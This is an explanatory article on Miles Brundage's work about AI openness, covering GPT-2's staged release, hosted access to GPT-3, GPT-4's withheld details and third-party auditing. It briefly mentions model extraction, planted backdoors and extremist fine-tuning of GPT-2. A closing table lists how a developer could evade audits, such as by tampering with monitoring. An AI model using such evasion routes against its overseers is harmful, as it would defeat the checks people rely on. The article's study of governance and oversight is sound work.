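# Miles Brundage on openness in AI: publication norms, staged release and open-weight models

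## Openness as a matter of degree: the 2018 Malicious Use report

Miles Brundage is an AI policy researcher who has worked since the late 2010s on questions including how much AI developers should publish and how widely they should release their systems. By his own account, he spent two years at ARPA-E, a US government energy research agency, before graduate school. He was a research fellow at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute from 2016 to 2018 and finished a PhD at Arizona State University in 2019. In 2018 he joined OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, as a research scientist on its policy team. He later became head of policy research and then senior adviser for AGI readiness (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means a system that could do most or all of what people can do). He left in October 2024, saying, as Fortune (2024) reported, that OpenAI had placed increasingly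 tight limits on what he could say in published research. On 15 January 2026, according to Fortune (2026), he announced the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that advocates independent audits of the leading AI companies. He is its executive director, and his profile at the think tank CNAS, *Dr. Miles Brundage*, also lists him as a member of the EU AI Act Scientific Panel.

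In the debate Brundage took part in, openness means how much of an AI result other people can see and use. A developer can describe an idea in a sentence, publish pseudocode (an outline of the algorithm, not a working program), post the source code, or add the data the model learned from. It can also post the trained model's weights, the numbers learned in training, which let anyone who has them run and alter the model. Or it can keep all of this private and let people use the model on the developer's servers.

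An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not the developer has also published the training data and code. Strictly, "open source" means releasing the weights plus enough code and information about the data for outsiders to study the model and rebuild it. Brundage and many others use "open source" loosely to mean open weights. This loose usage matters more now that companies such as Meta and DeepSeek release weights without the training data.

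Nobody can recall a model's weights after release, because every download is a complete working copy on somebody else's machine. A company that hosts a model itself can still change the terms, block an abusive customer or switch the model off. Brundage made the underlying point in 2019 on an 80,000 Hours podcast, *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope*, recorded the day OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2. He said that copies of a system are easy to produce once someone has trained it, and that this bears on how to release it. A published paper is just as hard to take back, but its readers still have to do the training themselves. A developer who shares too little can correct that later by sharing more, but can't undo sharing too much.

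### The argument for sometimes holding back

Brundage's main early work on these questions was collaborative. On 19 and 20 February 2017, he and Shahar Avin, of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, co-chaired a workshop in Oxford called "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence". On the second day, a smaller group voted on which countermeasures looked useful and tractable. A year later, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) surveyed how people might deliberately use AI to do harm, from automated hacking to weaponised drones to propaganda. It covered only technology that existed or was plausible within five years. Cussins (2018), in *How to Prepare for the Malicious Use of AI*, counted 26 authors from 14 institutions. Openness takes up only a few pages of the report and part of an appendix. Brundage is listed first, in order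 of contribution, but the authors acknowledged many disagreements among themselves, so a statement in the report may not be his personal opinion.

In 2018, machine-learning researchers put a large share of their new work online, in papers that gave anything from a rough sketch of a system to its full source code. Brundage and colleagues thought this did a lot of good, because researchers could build on one another's results and apply theory quickly.

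The report's next premise is that AI is dual-use, meaning that the same work can serve both harmful and beneficial ends. A program that searches software for flaws is useful both to people fixing them and to people breaking in. A drone that can deliver parcels is similar to one that can deliver explosives. Speaking for himself on a 2018 podcast from the start-up investor Y Combinator, Brundage went a little further and called AI "a dual-use, or even omni-use technology". He said the field should consider the kind of norms that biotechnology and computer security already had.

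The report's argument depends mostly on the premise that each additional thing a lab shares reduces the skill and computing power an outsider needs to get the same capability. Brundage was already thinking along these lines in June 2017, before the report came out, when he told Wiblin (2017), in *Miles Brundage on the world's desperate need for AI strategists*, that people with few resources would be able to do steadily more as AI spread. He had not yet decided whether to worry more about those people or about states and corporations, which have more resources but are sometimes accountable.

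Sharing everything by default could give attackers some tools, so the Malicious Use report asked whether researchers should delay or withhold certain findings for security reasons. There was a precedent in computer security, where people who find a flaw in an important system usually tell the developer privately and publish only after the developer has had a chance to fix it.

The precedent fits AI imperfectly. Delaying disclosure of a software flaw works because the flaw can be patched in the meantime. Brundage and his co-authors did not know what "patching" would amount to for an AI system, and they expected people to be much harder to secure against manipulation than computers. The case for withholding research is also incomplete without some reason to think attackers gain more from publication than defenders do. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) addresses this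 problem, and its answer depends partly on how much protection costs and how many others could reproduce the research anyway. For example, one group achieves very little by withholding its work if a dozen groups could do the same work within weeks.

### A scale from vague description to working model

Brundage and colleagues wrote that openness "is not a binary variable" and illustrated the point with a schematic diagram that was not based on data. It runs from a vague description of an achievement, through pseudocode, to source code with trained models and tutorials. As openness increases, reproducing the capability takes less skill. They also wondered whether there were really several axes, and whether anyone could estimate with any precision how much skill and computing each kind of disclosure saves.

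The Malicious Use report gives voice synthesis, software that imitates a particular person's speech, as an example of a capability that might be too risky to publish in full. At the time, a company called Lyrebird was reportedly about to sell it as a service. The report warns that fraudsters could use the software for targeted phishing and that propagandists could use it to fake people's statements. The report does not apply its own scale of openness to this example, but doing so is easy.

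If a lab announces only that it can imitate a given speaker's voice, a fraudster learns that this is possible but would still need a capable research team to do it. With pseudocode, a good machine-learning engineer could attempt a version after collecting speech data and paying for the training. Source code saves most of the programming, but labs often publish it without the hyperparameters, the settings that make it work well, and finding those takes time and expertise. If the lab posts the trained model with a tutorial, the fraudster needs little more than a computer and recordings of the victim.

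Each of these steps also helps honest people. The Malicious Use report mentions security testers, who could use a cloned voice to find out whether a company's staff would be fooled by one. Lyrebird's planned service is hard to place on the line, which is probably why a single axis isn't enough. A hosted service can reveal almost nothing about how the technology works while letting any customer use it. The diagram tracks what it takes to *reproduce* a capability, but a criminal often only needs to use it.

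### Four proposals and their weak points

The Malicious Use report called for further research on four ways of being less open in particular cases. One was pre-publication risk assessment, which means judging what harm a capability could do if it became widely available, then deciding whether to publish it and in how much detail. Computer-security researchers already did something similar, often publishing a proof of concept instead of a fully working exploit. For AI, the report suggested institutions that would withhold a result until safeguards existed, while still crediting the researchers who found it first. But it questioned whether anyone could tell in advance which capabilities were likely to be abused, and said such assessments might be premature because few critical systems yet relied on AI.

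The 2018 report also asked what kinds of assessment researchers would accept. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) later put a version of this question to machine-learning researchers, asking whether research institutions should have a strong norm or policy of serious discussion about the ethical implications of publishing. It interpreted the answers as a sign of interest in dealing with misuse, and found no significant difference between academics and people in industry. That is mildly encouraging for the proposal, though a researcher can welcome a discussion and still refuse to withhold anything afterwards.

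The Malicious Use report used the term "central access licensing" for letting customers use a capability on a provider's computers, under terms and conditions, without giving them the code. Companies already sold image recognition and sentiment analysis this way. The provider can limit the speed of use, which hinders attacks that depend on volume, and has legal recourse against anyone who breaks the terms.

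Brundage and colleagues listed serious drawbacks. Well-intentioned researchers lose access to the underlying technology along with criminals. A customer may be able to copy the model by model extraction, sending it many inputs, recording its outputs and training a second model to imitate them. Cheaper computing may let other people build the same thing anyway. The arrangement also concentrates power in a few organisations, whose insiders could misuse it or plant hidden backdoors. Some workshop participants thought concentration of power was the biggest threat from AI of any kind. The report records this view but does not pursue it, because its scope is limited to direct malicious use. This seems to me the largest gap in its treatment of openness, since a proposal that centralises control needs to be weighed against that threat.

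A third proposal was to share hazardous work only among trusted parties. Companies already exchange information about cyberattacks through dedicated centres, and an AI equivalent might admit organisations that have good security and agree to random inspections. Members could study an automated hacking tool together and publish it if they concluded that doing so would be harmless. This would keep part of the benefit of open source, where many people look for problems. Brundage had suggested a related idea to Wiblin in 2017, that developers might have to submit to safety monitoring to get the latest breakthroughs or computing power. His concern then was competitors skimping on safety, and he said the example was not fully worked out. The report's proposal was also incomplete, because it left open how to establish who deserves trust and how rival groups would come to trust one another enough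 to take part. The report also noted that the large technology companies that already pool security knowledge gain an advantage over everyone else.

Finally, the Malicious Use report called for AI researchers to learn from other dual-use fields, such as biological engineering and nuclear technology, which had built up both informal norms and hard law over many years. It treated cryptography as a cautionary example, because governments had run into difficulties when they tried to regulate encryption through export controls such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on sensitive exports. AI looks a good deal like encryption in that it consists of algorithms, runs on general-purpose hardware and has a huge range of legitimate uses. The report raised the concern that governments would turn to the same controls by default, and suggested that this might well be a path to avoid.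 The comparison also counts against the report's own hopes for restraint, because AI research is hard to contain for the same reasons encryption was.

### What the authors did not claim

Brundage and colleagues wrote that they were not proposing a specific solution, though some people read these ideas as a plan for closing the field. They wanted a discussion of whether and when the reasons against sharing outweigh the reasons for it, and the appendix consists largely of questions. They repeated that openness had clear benefits and that any policy reducing it should be sensitive to them. OpenAI, some of whose staff co-wrote the report, was slightly firmer in its own summary, which presented risk assessment and selective sharing as "potential solutions". Brundage and colleagues were not neutral either, and ended by urging the field to start analysing new openness models at once and, where appropriate,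 to experiment with them.

The Malicious Use report also said that limits on code would not be enough, because some researchers would not comply and well-resourced attackers could get the code by espionage. It aimed to reduce the risk from less capable attackers by combining responsible disclosure with more secure systems and better-informed policymakers.

The same point answers the most obvious complaint from defenders of open research. Futurism's *Making AI More Secret Could Prevent Us From Making It Better* argued a version of it, that restricting access won't keep AI from people who mean harm and may hinder people trying to do good. The Malicious Use report had already conceded most of this for hostile intelligence services. The objection is much weaker for small-time fraudsters, since the lack of a model or tutorial may be a real obstacle to them.

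Futurism's other point is stronger. Machine-learning systems had picked up racial and gender biases from their training data, and researchers could find such faults by examining one another's code. The report has no good answer because it excluded unintentional harms, such as algorithmic bias, from its scope. It acknowledges in general terms that restriction slows research and hinders legitimate uses, but it never weighs the loss of this check on bias. *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (2019) points out that people who regard openness as a fundamental value in research may oppose such limits on principle.

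Futurism also complained that AI was secretive enough already, with Google, Microsoft and Amazon keeping their algorithms proprietary. Brundage and colleagues shared this concern about secrecy. In a note beside their proposals, they warned against using misuse as an excuse for more secrecy than the risk requires, for instance when the real motive is "corporate competitiveness". Anyone who adopts new limits on publication, they wrote, should give the reasons publicly so that others can evaluate them. They took as their model the debate among biologists over gain-of-function research, in which scientists make organisms more dangerous in order to understand a threat. Outsiders would struggle to evaluate an AI company's reasons in this way, because a developer that withholds a model also withholds much of the evidence they would need.

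## Staged release: GPT-2 and the burden of proof

The Malicious Use report proposed that labs consider how other people might use a model before publishing it. In 2019 Brundage and his colleagues at OpenAI had to make that judgement about their own model, GPT-2. They came to call their method staged release. A developer publishes a family of models one at a time, usually from weakest to strongest, and pauses after each to study how people use and misuse it. If a small model causes trouble, the developer can hold back the next one.

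### Four models in nine months

OpenAI trained GPT-2, a language model, to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. The largest version has about 1.5 billion parameters (individual weights). It could write a page or more of coherent prose, though it needed a few tries and sometimes made mistakes such as describing fires burning under water.

Brundage was one of seven credited authors of OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), which announced GPT-2 on 14 February. They feared people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate spam, phishing and abuse. OpenAI therefore released only a much smaller version, with a technical paper and code for generating text. It called the decision an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and promised to discuss it publicly in six months. OpenAI knew some researchers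 could reproduce the model, but it hoped to limit how many would do so at first and to give the field time for discussion.

| 2019 | Model released | Published with it | Still withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Paper, code for generating text | The three larger models, training data, training code |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four models, part of the training data, a simple detector | The two largest models, except from research partners |
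| August | 774 million | Technical report, template agreement for sharing models | The largest model, except from partners |
| November | About 1.5 billion | Stronger detector, updated report | None of the four models |

The February announcement gave no release schedule and did not use the term "staged release". The term appeared in a May update, with Brundage as first-listed author. In it, OpenAI said that many groups could already train something like the 355-million-parameter model, and that this model had much less potential for misuse than the largest one. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) described the May policy as a revision of OpenAI's stance.

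OpenAI also gave four research institutions early access to the larger models. Cornell University studied whether readers believed the text the models wrote, and a terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute studied what extremists could do with the models. The universities of Oregon and Texas worked on bias and detection.

### What OpenAI and its partners found

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) is the main record of this work. In Cornell's early tests, a person picked the most readable three or four of 20 articles from each model. Readers found these articles credible about 66% of the time for the 355-million-parameter model and around 75% of the time for the two largest models, which was statistically similar to the figure for real New York Times articles.

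Hand-picked stories show what a patient propagandist could do but are weaker evidence about mass production, so Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain ran a second survey without hand-picking. Each model generated 300 stories from the opening sentence of a Times article about a seized North Korean cargo ship, and a program removed stray advertisements. For each model, 200 people each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. On a combined scale of 1 to 10, the 355-million-parameter model averaged 6.07, the 774-million model 6.72 and the largest 6.91, with no statistically significant difference between the last two. Many readers who noticed errors explained them away because the story seemed plausible.

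In November OpenAI gave the small gap between the top two scores as a reason to release the largest model. That gap is less reassuring than it looks, because the significant jump was between 355 and 774 million parameters, and OpenAI had published the 774-million model before these results came out. If a developer compares each model only with the one before, small increases can add up to a large one.

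Detectors did fairly well in the laboratory. The simple one from May distinguished GPT-2's unrestricted output from human text with 88% accuracy for the smallest model and 74% for the largest, where guessing would score 50%. By November OpenAI had a detector that was about 95% accurate on the largest model, but it had estimated in August that a working system would need 99.9% or more. If 1% of a million posts were machine-written and a detector were right 95% of the time on both kinds, it would catch 9,500 of the 10,000 machine-written posts and wrongly flag 49,500 human ones, so about five in six flagged posts would be human-written.

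OpenAI looked for actual misuse by monitoring websites and forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate campaigns. Solaiman and colleagues reported that people there discussed misusing GPT-2, mostly after the first wave of press coverage, but showed little technical understanding. OpenAI found no sign that they were writing code to carry out their ideas. The Middlebury researchers showed that misuse was possible by training copies of GPT-2 further on white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist-Leninist and anarchist texts. The copies produced propaganda broadly consistent with each ideology. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that forum monitoring can't reveal much about intelligence services or sophisticated criminals, and mentioned that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models.

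### Why one developer's restraint may fail

By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. One replicator, Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, described in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* how he trained a full-size model in about a week on Google's specialised chips. He meant to publish it, but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. His version was weaker than OpenAI's, so keeping it private was partly symbolic. But he argued in *Addendum* that somebody could use his model as a "shortcut" to a better one and save a good deal of computing.

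Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues at Brown University chose instead to release their own 1.5-billion-parameter model in August, shortly after OpenAI had reported that nobody had yet published one of that size. In *OpenGPT-2*, they pointed out that OpenAI's delay worked only if such models were hard to replicate.

Brundage had just co-written a more general account of this problem, *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019). The paper describes how AI companies could face a collective action problem, investing too little in safety even if all of them would prefer to invest more. Customers, courts and regulators usually push companies to make safe products, but that pressure is weaker in AI because buyers can't easily judge a system's safety and much of the harm falls on other people. If coming first is worth more than coming second, a company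 that cuts its testing to move faster gives its rivals a reason to cut theirs. If they all do so, they end up in roughly the same order as before, with riskier products.

The paper sets it out as a game between two companies, each of which can cooperate (keep up its safety work) or defect (cut it). Let *p* be the probability that a company gives to its rival cooperating. Call its payoff *a* if both cooperate, *b* if it cooperates alone, *c* if it defects alone and *d* if both defect. It should cooperate when

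*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

In an invented example, two companies each get a payoff of 4 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one cooperates, it gets 0 and the other gets 3. Each company should cooperate only if it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. Raising the payoff for cooperating alone from 0 to 1 lowers that threshold to one-half.

Askell and colleagues drew five conditions for cooperation from the inequality. Companies are more likely to cooperate when they trust one another more (a higher *p*), gain more from joint restraint, lose less if a rival takes advantage of them, gain less by taking advantage of a rival, and fare worse if everybody defects. To bring these conditions about, Askell and colleagues proposed correcting mistaken beliefs about risks and rivals' intentions, and doing joint safety research within the limits of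 competition law. They also wanted companies to open more of their work to scrutiny, for example by explaining release decisions or paying outsiders to find flaws. Finally, they proposed rewarding high standards and penalising low ones through public praise or criticism, money, law, or early access to new computing power.

The argument assumes at least a moderate advantage to being first, which the authors admitted may not exist. It concerns safety work in general, and GPT-2's release appears only in a footnote. Publication is a harder case. A company that tests its product carefully has a safer product even if its rivals don't test theirs, but withholding a model protects nobody once an equivalent is out. If ten groups could each publish such a model, and each independently had a 90% chance of withholding it, the chance that all ten would withhold is only about 35%.

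The proposed remedies got a modest test in 2019. Conversation was enough to persuade Leahy to hold back his model. Hugging Face, a language-technology company, and the Allen Institute for AI also held back larger models of their own. But nothing obliged the Brown group to do the same, and Solaiman and colleagues admitted that they mostly could not find out how far other replication efforts had got.

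### The critics of 2019

Many academics thought the danger was overblown, and some suspected a publicity stunt, since OpenAI had demonstrated the model to selected news outlets while other researchers could not examine it. Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), published on the machine-learning site fast.ai, presented a case for releasing the model but did not conclude whether OpenAI should have released it.

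On the other side, The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision, while conceding that GPT-2 probably wouldn't break the internet. It argued that fake material had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth. One danger it described was astroturfing, or faking grassroots support. But the publicity is hard to defend on OpenAI's own terms, because Solaiman and colleagues thought media attention had caused much of the early talk of misuse.

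Withholding a model also hinders science, because outsiders can't check results or build defences with a model they don't have. Vanya Cohen, one of the Brown replicators, told MIT Technology Review that OpenAI's policy slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because large language models were the best tools for detecting their own output. Solaiman and colleagues agreed that release helps defenders, but replied that it also enables misuse and that the defences are imperfect. OpenAI's own results partly support Solaiman and colleagues, because its best detector used a different kind of model, one poorly suited to generating text. OpenAI still needed samples of GPT-2's output to train the detector, but it had published such samples in May, so outsiders could do some of this work without the full model.

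Early access for partners was another response to the complaint about science, but it gave OpenAI some control over what its critics could publish. Partners had to submit manuscripts to OpenAI 30 days before sending them to a publisher and get its written approval, which it could refuse only on safety grounds. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) noted more generally that auditors may fear losing access if they share unflattering results, and proposed a neutral "staged release board" to decide who gets early access.

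Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought the staged release was not very useful for a model that was so easy to copy, but possibly valuable as a precedent. By November OpenAI was defending it in a similar way, saying it had kept to its plan to give the field a test case of a full staged release. Other developers had released larger language models since August, so the final delay probably did little to keep the capability from anyone.

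### The 2025 dispute

Six years later, in *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI gave a new explanation for its caution with GPT-2. It said it used to expect AGI to arrive as a sudden jump from toy systems to world-changing ones. In that case, a developer could only practise for the jump by treating weak systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", as OpenAI said it had done with GPT-2. It now expects continuous progress, in which the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. This is its case for iterative deployment, which means releasing systems step by step and learning from how people use them.

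Brundage, who had left OpenAI the previous autumn, replied on X in March 2025. He praised most of the post but said that GPT-2's release "was 100% consistent" with iterative deployment and had foreshadowed it (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*). He wrote that OpenAI had released the model in increments and shared lessons at each step, and that none of its caution depended on expecting AGI to arrive suddenly.

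The documents from 2019 mostly support him. In the February announcement, OpenAI described harms such as spam and fake news, which require no leap to AGI, and wrote that it expected safety concerns to grow over time. In their cooperation paper, Brundage and his co-authors said that a company could gain from being first even if progress was continuous. OpenAI's version has some support too. Jack Clark, then its policy director, told MIT Technology Review in 2019 that a field trying to build AGI would need "a huge amount of historical examples" of handling high-stakes research. Rehearsal was evidently one motive, but it makes sense whether progress is sudden or gradual.

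Even so, Brundage's "100%" is too strong. OpenAI did not announce a sequence of releases until May 2019. And each stage of GPT-2's release was irreversible, unlike the release of a system that OpenAI hosts itself, such as the later GPT-3.

His larger objection was about the burden of proof. He thought the passage on GPT-2 implied that concerns were alarmist without "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers", and that the company should otherwise "just keep shipping". He called this a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI.

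OpenAI's post does not state such a rule. It says that the best time to act is before risks fully materialise, and that OpenAI may limit some future systems to trusted users or controlled settings. It also does not say outright that the critics of 2019 were right, although Nolan read it as essentially arguing that. Brundage's worry is more convincing as a worry about precedent, because if a company remembers GPT-2 as a false alarm, the next employee with an unproven concern will find it harder to get a hearing. In April 2025, a month after his posts, Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company no longer counted mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. Those are close to the harms that had led it to withhold GPT-2.

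### Does the lack of harm show that the caution was mistaken?

No wave of GPT-2 propaganda followed the full release, which is weak evidence that the fears were exaggerated. If the model had a 10% chance of causing serious harm, there was still a 90% chance that nothing would go wrong, so one release without visible harm barely helps distinguish that risk from no risk at all. OpenAI's monitoring could also have missed the most capable users. And nobody can directly test whether the delay helped, because we can't observe what would have happened if OpenAI had released the full model immediately.

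The blogger thezvi defended the decision on similar grounds in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, arguing that the concerns look silly only in hindsight and that the purpose of going step by step is to test whether a model is harmless while one can still turn it off. That doesn't quite apply to GPT-2, because OpenAI couldn't turn off a version it had already released, though it could still withhold the next one. Clark has been more self-critical. In a retrospective quoted in *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024), he compared the episode to trading on financial markets, where a person can be right about what is coming and still get the timing wrong.

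A better argument against the caution, which doesn't rely on hindsight, is that delaying GPT-2's release could probably prevent only a small part of any harm, because there were more than five replications by August. Whether a delay prevents enough harm to justify its drawbacks also depends on how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. A delay could prevent much more of the harm from a model that nobody else is close to building.

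Those who favour caution also have a burden of proof. In May 2019 OpenAI listed the factors it was weighing, including ease of use, likely replication and demand for beneficial uses, but set no thresholds. In August, in the post that released the 774-million-parameter model, it said that the credibility results had made it more cautious about releasing language models. No finding stopped any stage of the release. Unless a lab names in advance a result that would halt or allow the next release, it can learn little from the gaps between releases, whether it is cautious or hasty.

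Even good lessons from one model may not apply to the next. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and change little, and he doubted that OpenAI's future systems would differ so little. MIRI, a research institute that works on the risks of superintelligent AI, went further in *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*. It argued that if a system has a decent chance of causing human extinction, a developer should wait until it knows how to avoid that, rather than build the system and learn along the way.

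In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI reported that limited internal use of a new model had exposed failures that earlier tests had missed. The company paused access, added safeguards and then restored limited access. It took the episode as support for iterative deployment.

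## Access without weights, and disclosure by developers

A developer can keep a model's weights private and still tell the public how it built and tested the model and how people have misused it. It can also release the weights and say almost nothing about the training data. People call both releasing weights and disclosing information "openness", but the risks are different. A fraudster can use released weights as a working tool but gains very little from a count of last year's banned accounts. From 2020 on, Brundage's work largely accepts limits on sharing models and asks developers to disclose more about them.

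### Checking a company's claims

In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), Brundage, Avin and colleagues asked how outsiders could check what AI companies say about themselves. The paper has 59 authors, and according to a note in it, those other than the five lead authors may not endorse all of it. Brundage is a lead author, so the paper is better evidence of his own opinion than the Malicious Use report is.

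By then, many companies had published ethical principles, but these were too vague to hold anyone to. The paper called for "verifiable claims", meaning falsifiable statements that evidence can support or undermine. For example, a company's statement that it removed customers' names from its training data is much easier to check than a promise to build AI responsibly, provided someone is allowed to look at the data.

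Brundage and colleagues accepted that developers have "justifiable concerns" about revealing trade secrets, personal information and systems that people could misuse, but objected when those concerns led developers to evade scrutiny. Their main solution was third-party auditing, in which an independent auditor sees private material under secure conditions and reports whether the developer's claims are accurate. They did not settle who would conduct the audits or pay for them, and recommended a task force to study both questions.

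They also wanted developers to share AI incidents, in which a system's unexpected or undesired behavior causes or could cause harm. Reporting an incident embarrasses only the company that reports it, but its rivals also learn from the report. The paper therefore proposed that a neutral body collect reports in confidence and remove the company's name, but conceded that this would not show whether a company had reported every incident.

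Their other proposal on openness was for governments to buy academics far more computing power. Researchers can test a commercial model remotely, but a local copy is easier to test and may reveal problems that remote testing misses. Brundage and colleagues also wanted academics to be able to build open-source alternatives to commercial systems. Labs still published most of their research in 2020, so what held academics back was often the cost of computing. Brundage and colleagues accepted secrecy about some systems but valued open models as a check on closed ones.

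### GPT-3 as a hosted service

In June 2020 OpenAI began offering access to GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times the size of its predecessor, GPT-2. Customers connected their own programs to the model on OpenAI's servers through an API (application programming interface). OpenAI published a paper on GPT-3 but not the weights. This arrangement put into practice the "central access" idea from the Malicious Use report.

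Because every request passes through its machines, OpenAI can monitor use, limit it and cut a customer off. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (OpenAI, 2022), with Brundage as first-listed author, describes how it used this control. OpenAI started with a private beta, reviewed what customers planned to build, and limited how much text they could generate and how fast. It tested riskier uses with a few customers before allowing them more widely. By March 2022 it was confident enough in its ability to catch misuse to end the waiting list.

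OpenAI could also correct its own mistakes. It had capped the length of GPT-3's answers because past propagandists had written long misleading articles by hand. In a later pilot study, the caps had little effect on violations of OpenAI's rules. The company came to think that short posts that amplify misleading content might be the greater danger.

Under this arrangement, outside researchers can send inputs and read outputs, but they can't examine the weights, retrain the model freely or remove its safeguards to see how it behaves without them. The provider may also change the model after an experiment, so that nobody can repeat it. Researchers need the provider's permission too. OpenAI offered them subsidised access for work on topics "of particular interest to us", such as bias and misuse. This is useful but gives the company some influence over what outsiders study.

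### What OpenAI expected and what it found

OpenAI designed its rules and monitoring mainly around the dangers it expected, such as misleading political content from GPT-3 and malicious software from Codex, its code-writing model. By 2022 it had caught and stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes than disinformation, including spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. OpenAI had not anticipated some of this misuse, and some was more common than it had expected.

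These observations are more direct than anything OpenAI could learn about GPT-2, whose misuse it had to look for on internet forums. They still don't show that the fear of propaganda was mistaken. The "hundreds" are only the people OpenAI caught, and the post doesn't give the total number of users or break down the cases by type of misuse. As with GPT-2, the most skilled users may have escaped notice.

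OpenAI acknowledged several of these limits. It said that many risks and impacts were hard to measure, and that academic tests often didn't reflect the misuse it saw. Its own studies of social impact had "often raised more questions than answers". It had also been slow to deal with some misuse where it lacked a clear policy. OpenAI, which sold the system, believed its approach had reduced harm compared with a more hands-off one. It published no figures to support this, so readers had to take its word for it. It said only that it was exploring ways to share statistics on safety incidents.

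### GPT-4 and the excuse of safety

The main objection to Brundage's position is that a company can cite safety to keep secrets it would want to keep anyway. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report*, from March 2023, is a good test case. It gave the model's scores on exams and other tests, and came with a system card, a document on the risks OpenAI had found and its attempts to reduce them. But OpenAI withheld the model's size and architecture, the hardware and computing power used to train it, the training method, and how it had assembled the data. The GPT-3 paper had given that model's size, 175 billion parameters, and described its training data.

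OpenAI gave two reasons for withholding these details, "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. But the two reasons apply to much the same facts, since a training method that would help a reckless developer catch up would also help a careful competitor. OpenAI did state its commercial motive openly, and the Malicious Use report had warned against disguising such motives as concern about misuse. But OpenAI did not explain which reason applied to which detail. The safety case for withholding the training method is plausible. It is much weaker for a general description of the data sources, which would be of little use to a criminal and would help researchers look for bias.

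The GPT-4 report also weakened one of the remedies from 2020, because free computing power doesn't help academics reproduce a commercial model if the developer no longer says how it made the model. OpenAI did say it planned to show further details to third parties, who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. That resembles an audit, except that OpenAI would choose the advisers and had not promised to publish their advice.

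Brundage was at OpenAI at the time, and he later credited his teams with leading the work on its first several system cards. He does not mention the decision to withhold GPT-4's details in his account of his departure, so OpenAI's reasoning can't be assumed to be his.

### Why Brundage left

In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, from October 2024, Brundage wrote that the constraints on publishing at OpenAI had "become too much" for him. He said the company had become so prominent, and reviewed its publications from so many angles, that he found it hard to publish on everything that mattered to him. He thought some limits were reasonable in industry and had helped write several versions of OpenAI's policies, though he had not always agreed with the company's stance.

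Brundage also wanted to be less biased, and thought people were right to question policy ideas from an industry with money at stake. He felt he had done much of what he set out to do at OpenAI. He declined to say which reason mattered most, so saying that he resigned over censorship would be too simple.

Fortune noted that he was not the first person at OpenAI to have trouble over research. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had earlier rebuked a board member, Helen Toner, for co-writing a safety paper that implicitly criticised the company. Such pressures matter especially for hosted models, because much of what the public knows about their misuse comes from the companies' own staff.

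### What AVERI wants companies to show

AVERI, the institute Brundage co-founded in 2025, took up the audit proposal from five years earlier. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage argued that companies shouldn't "check their own homework" on safety, whether AI is an ordinary technology or an unusually dangerous one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, gives the details. It concentrates on closed-weight models, whose developers keep the weights private, and only part of it applies to open-weight models. Again, many of its authors may not endorse every claim, but the paper names Brundage, the corresponding author, as an exception.

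Brundage and colleagues wrote that companies could and should publish more than they do, but that publication alone can't establish whether a company's claims are true. Many relevant details are confidential, often for good reason, and take expertise to interpret. They therefore argued that auditors should see much more than the public does. Depending on the audit, this could include model versions without safeguards, records of computing use, internal risk assessments, incident reports, meeting notes and staff interviews.

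They also want auditors to examine the whole company. An audit could correctly find that a company's best-known product is well controlled but miss a riskier model that only its employees use. Their four "AI Assurance Levels" indicate how much confidence an audit can justify.

| Level | Length | What auditors can see | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Usually a few weeks | Several versions of one system through an API, and some internal information | Undisclosed systems, and any deliberate concealment |
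| 2 | At least months | More of the system's workings, safety documents, records of decisions, staff across the company | Long-running concealment, hidden training runs |
| 3 | Several years | All models including weights, and any process or decision | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| 4 | Continuous | Everything above, plus checks on hardware and unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion, compromised chip supplies |

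The authors recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI, meaning systems within about a year of the state of the art, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They estimate, with great uncertainty, that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more. In January 2026 they considered the two higher levels not yet feasible. Audits at the lower two levels can't reliably catch a company that sets out to deceive its auditors, so outsiders would still have to trust the company to some degree.

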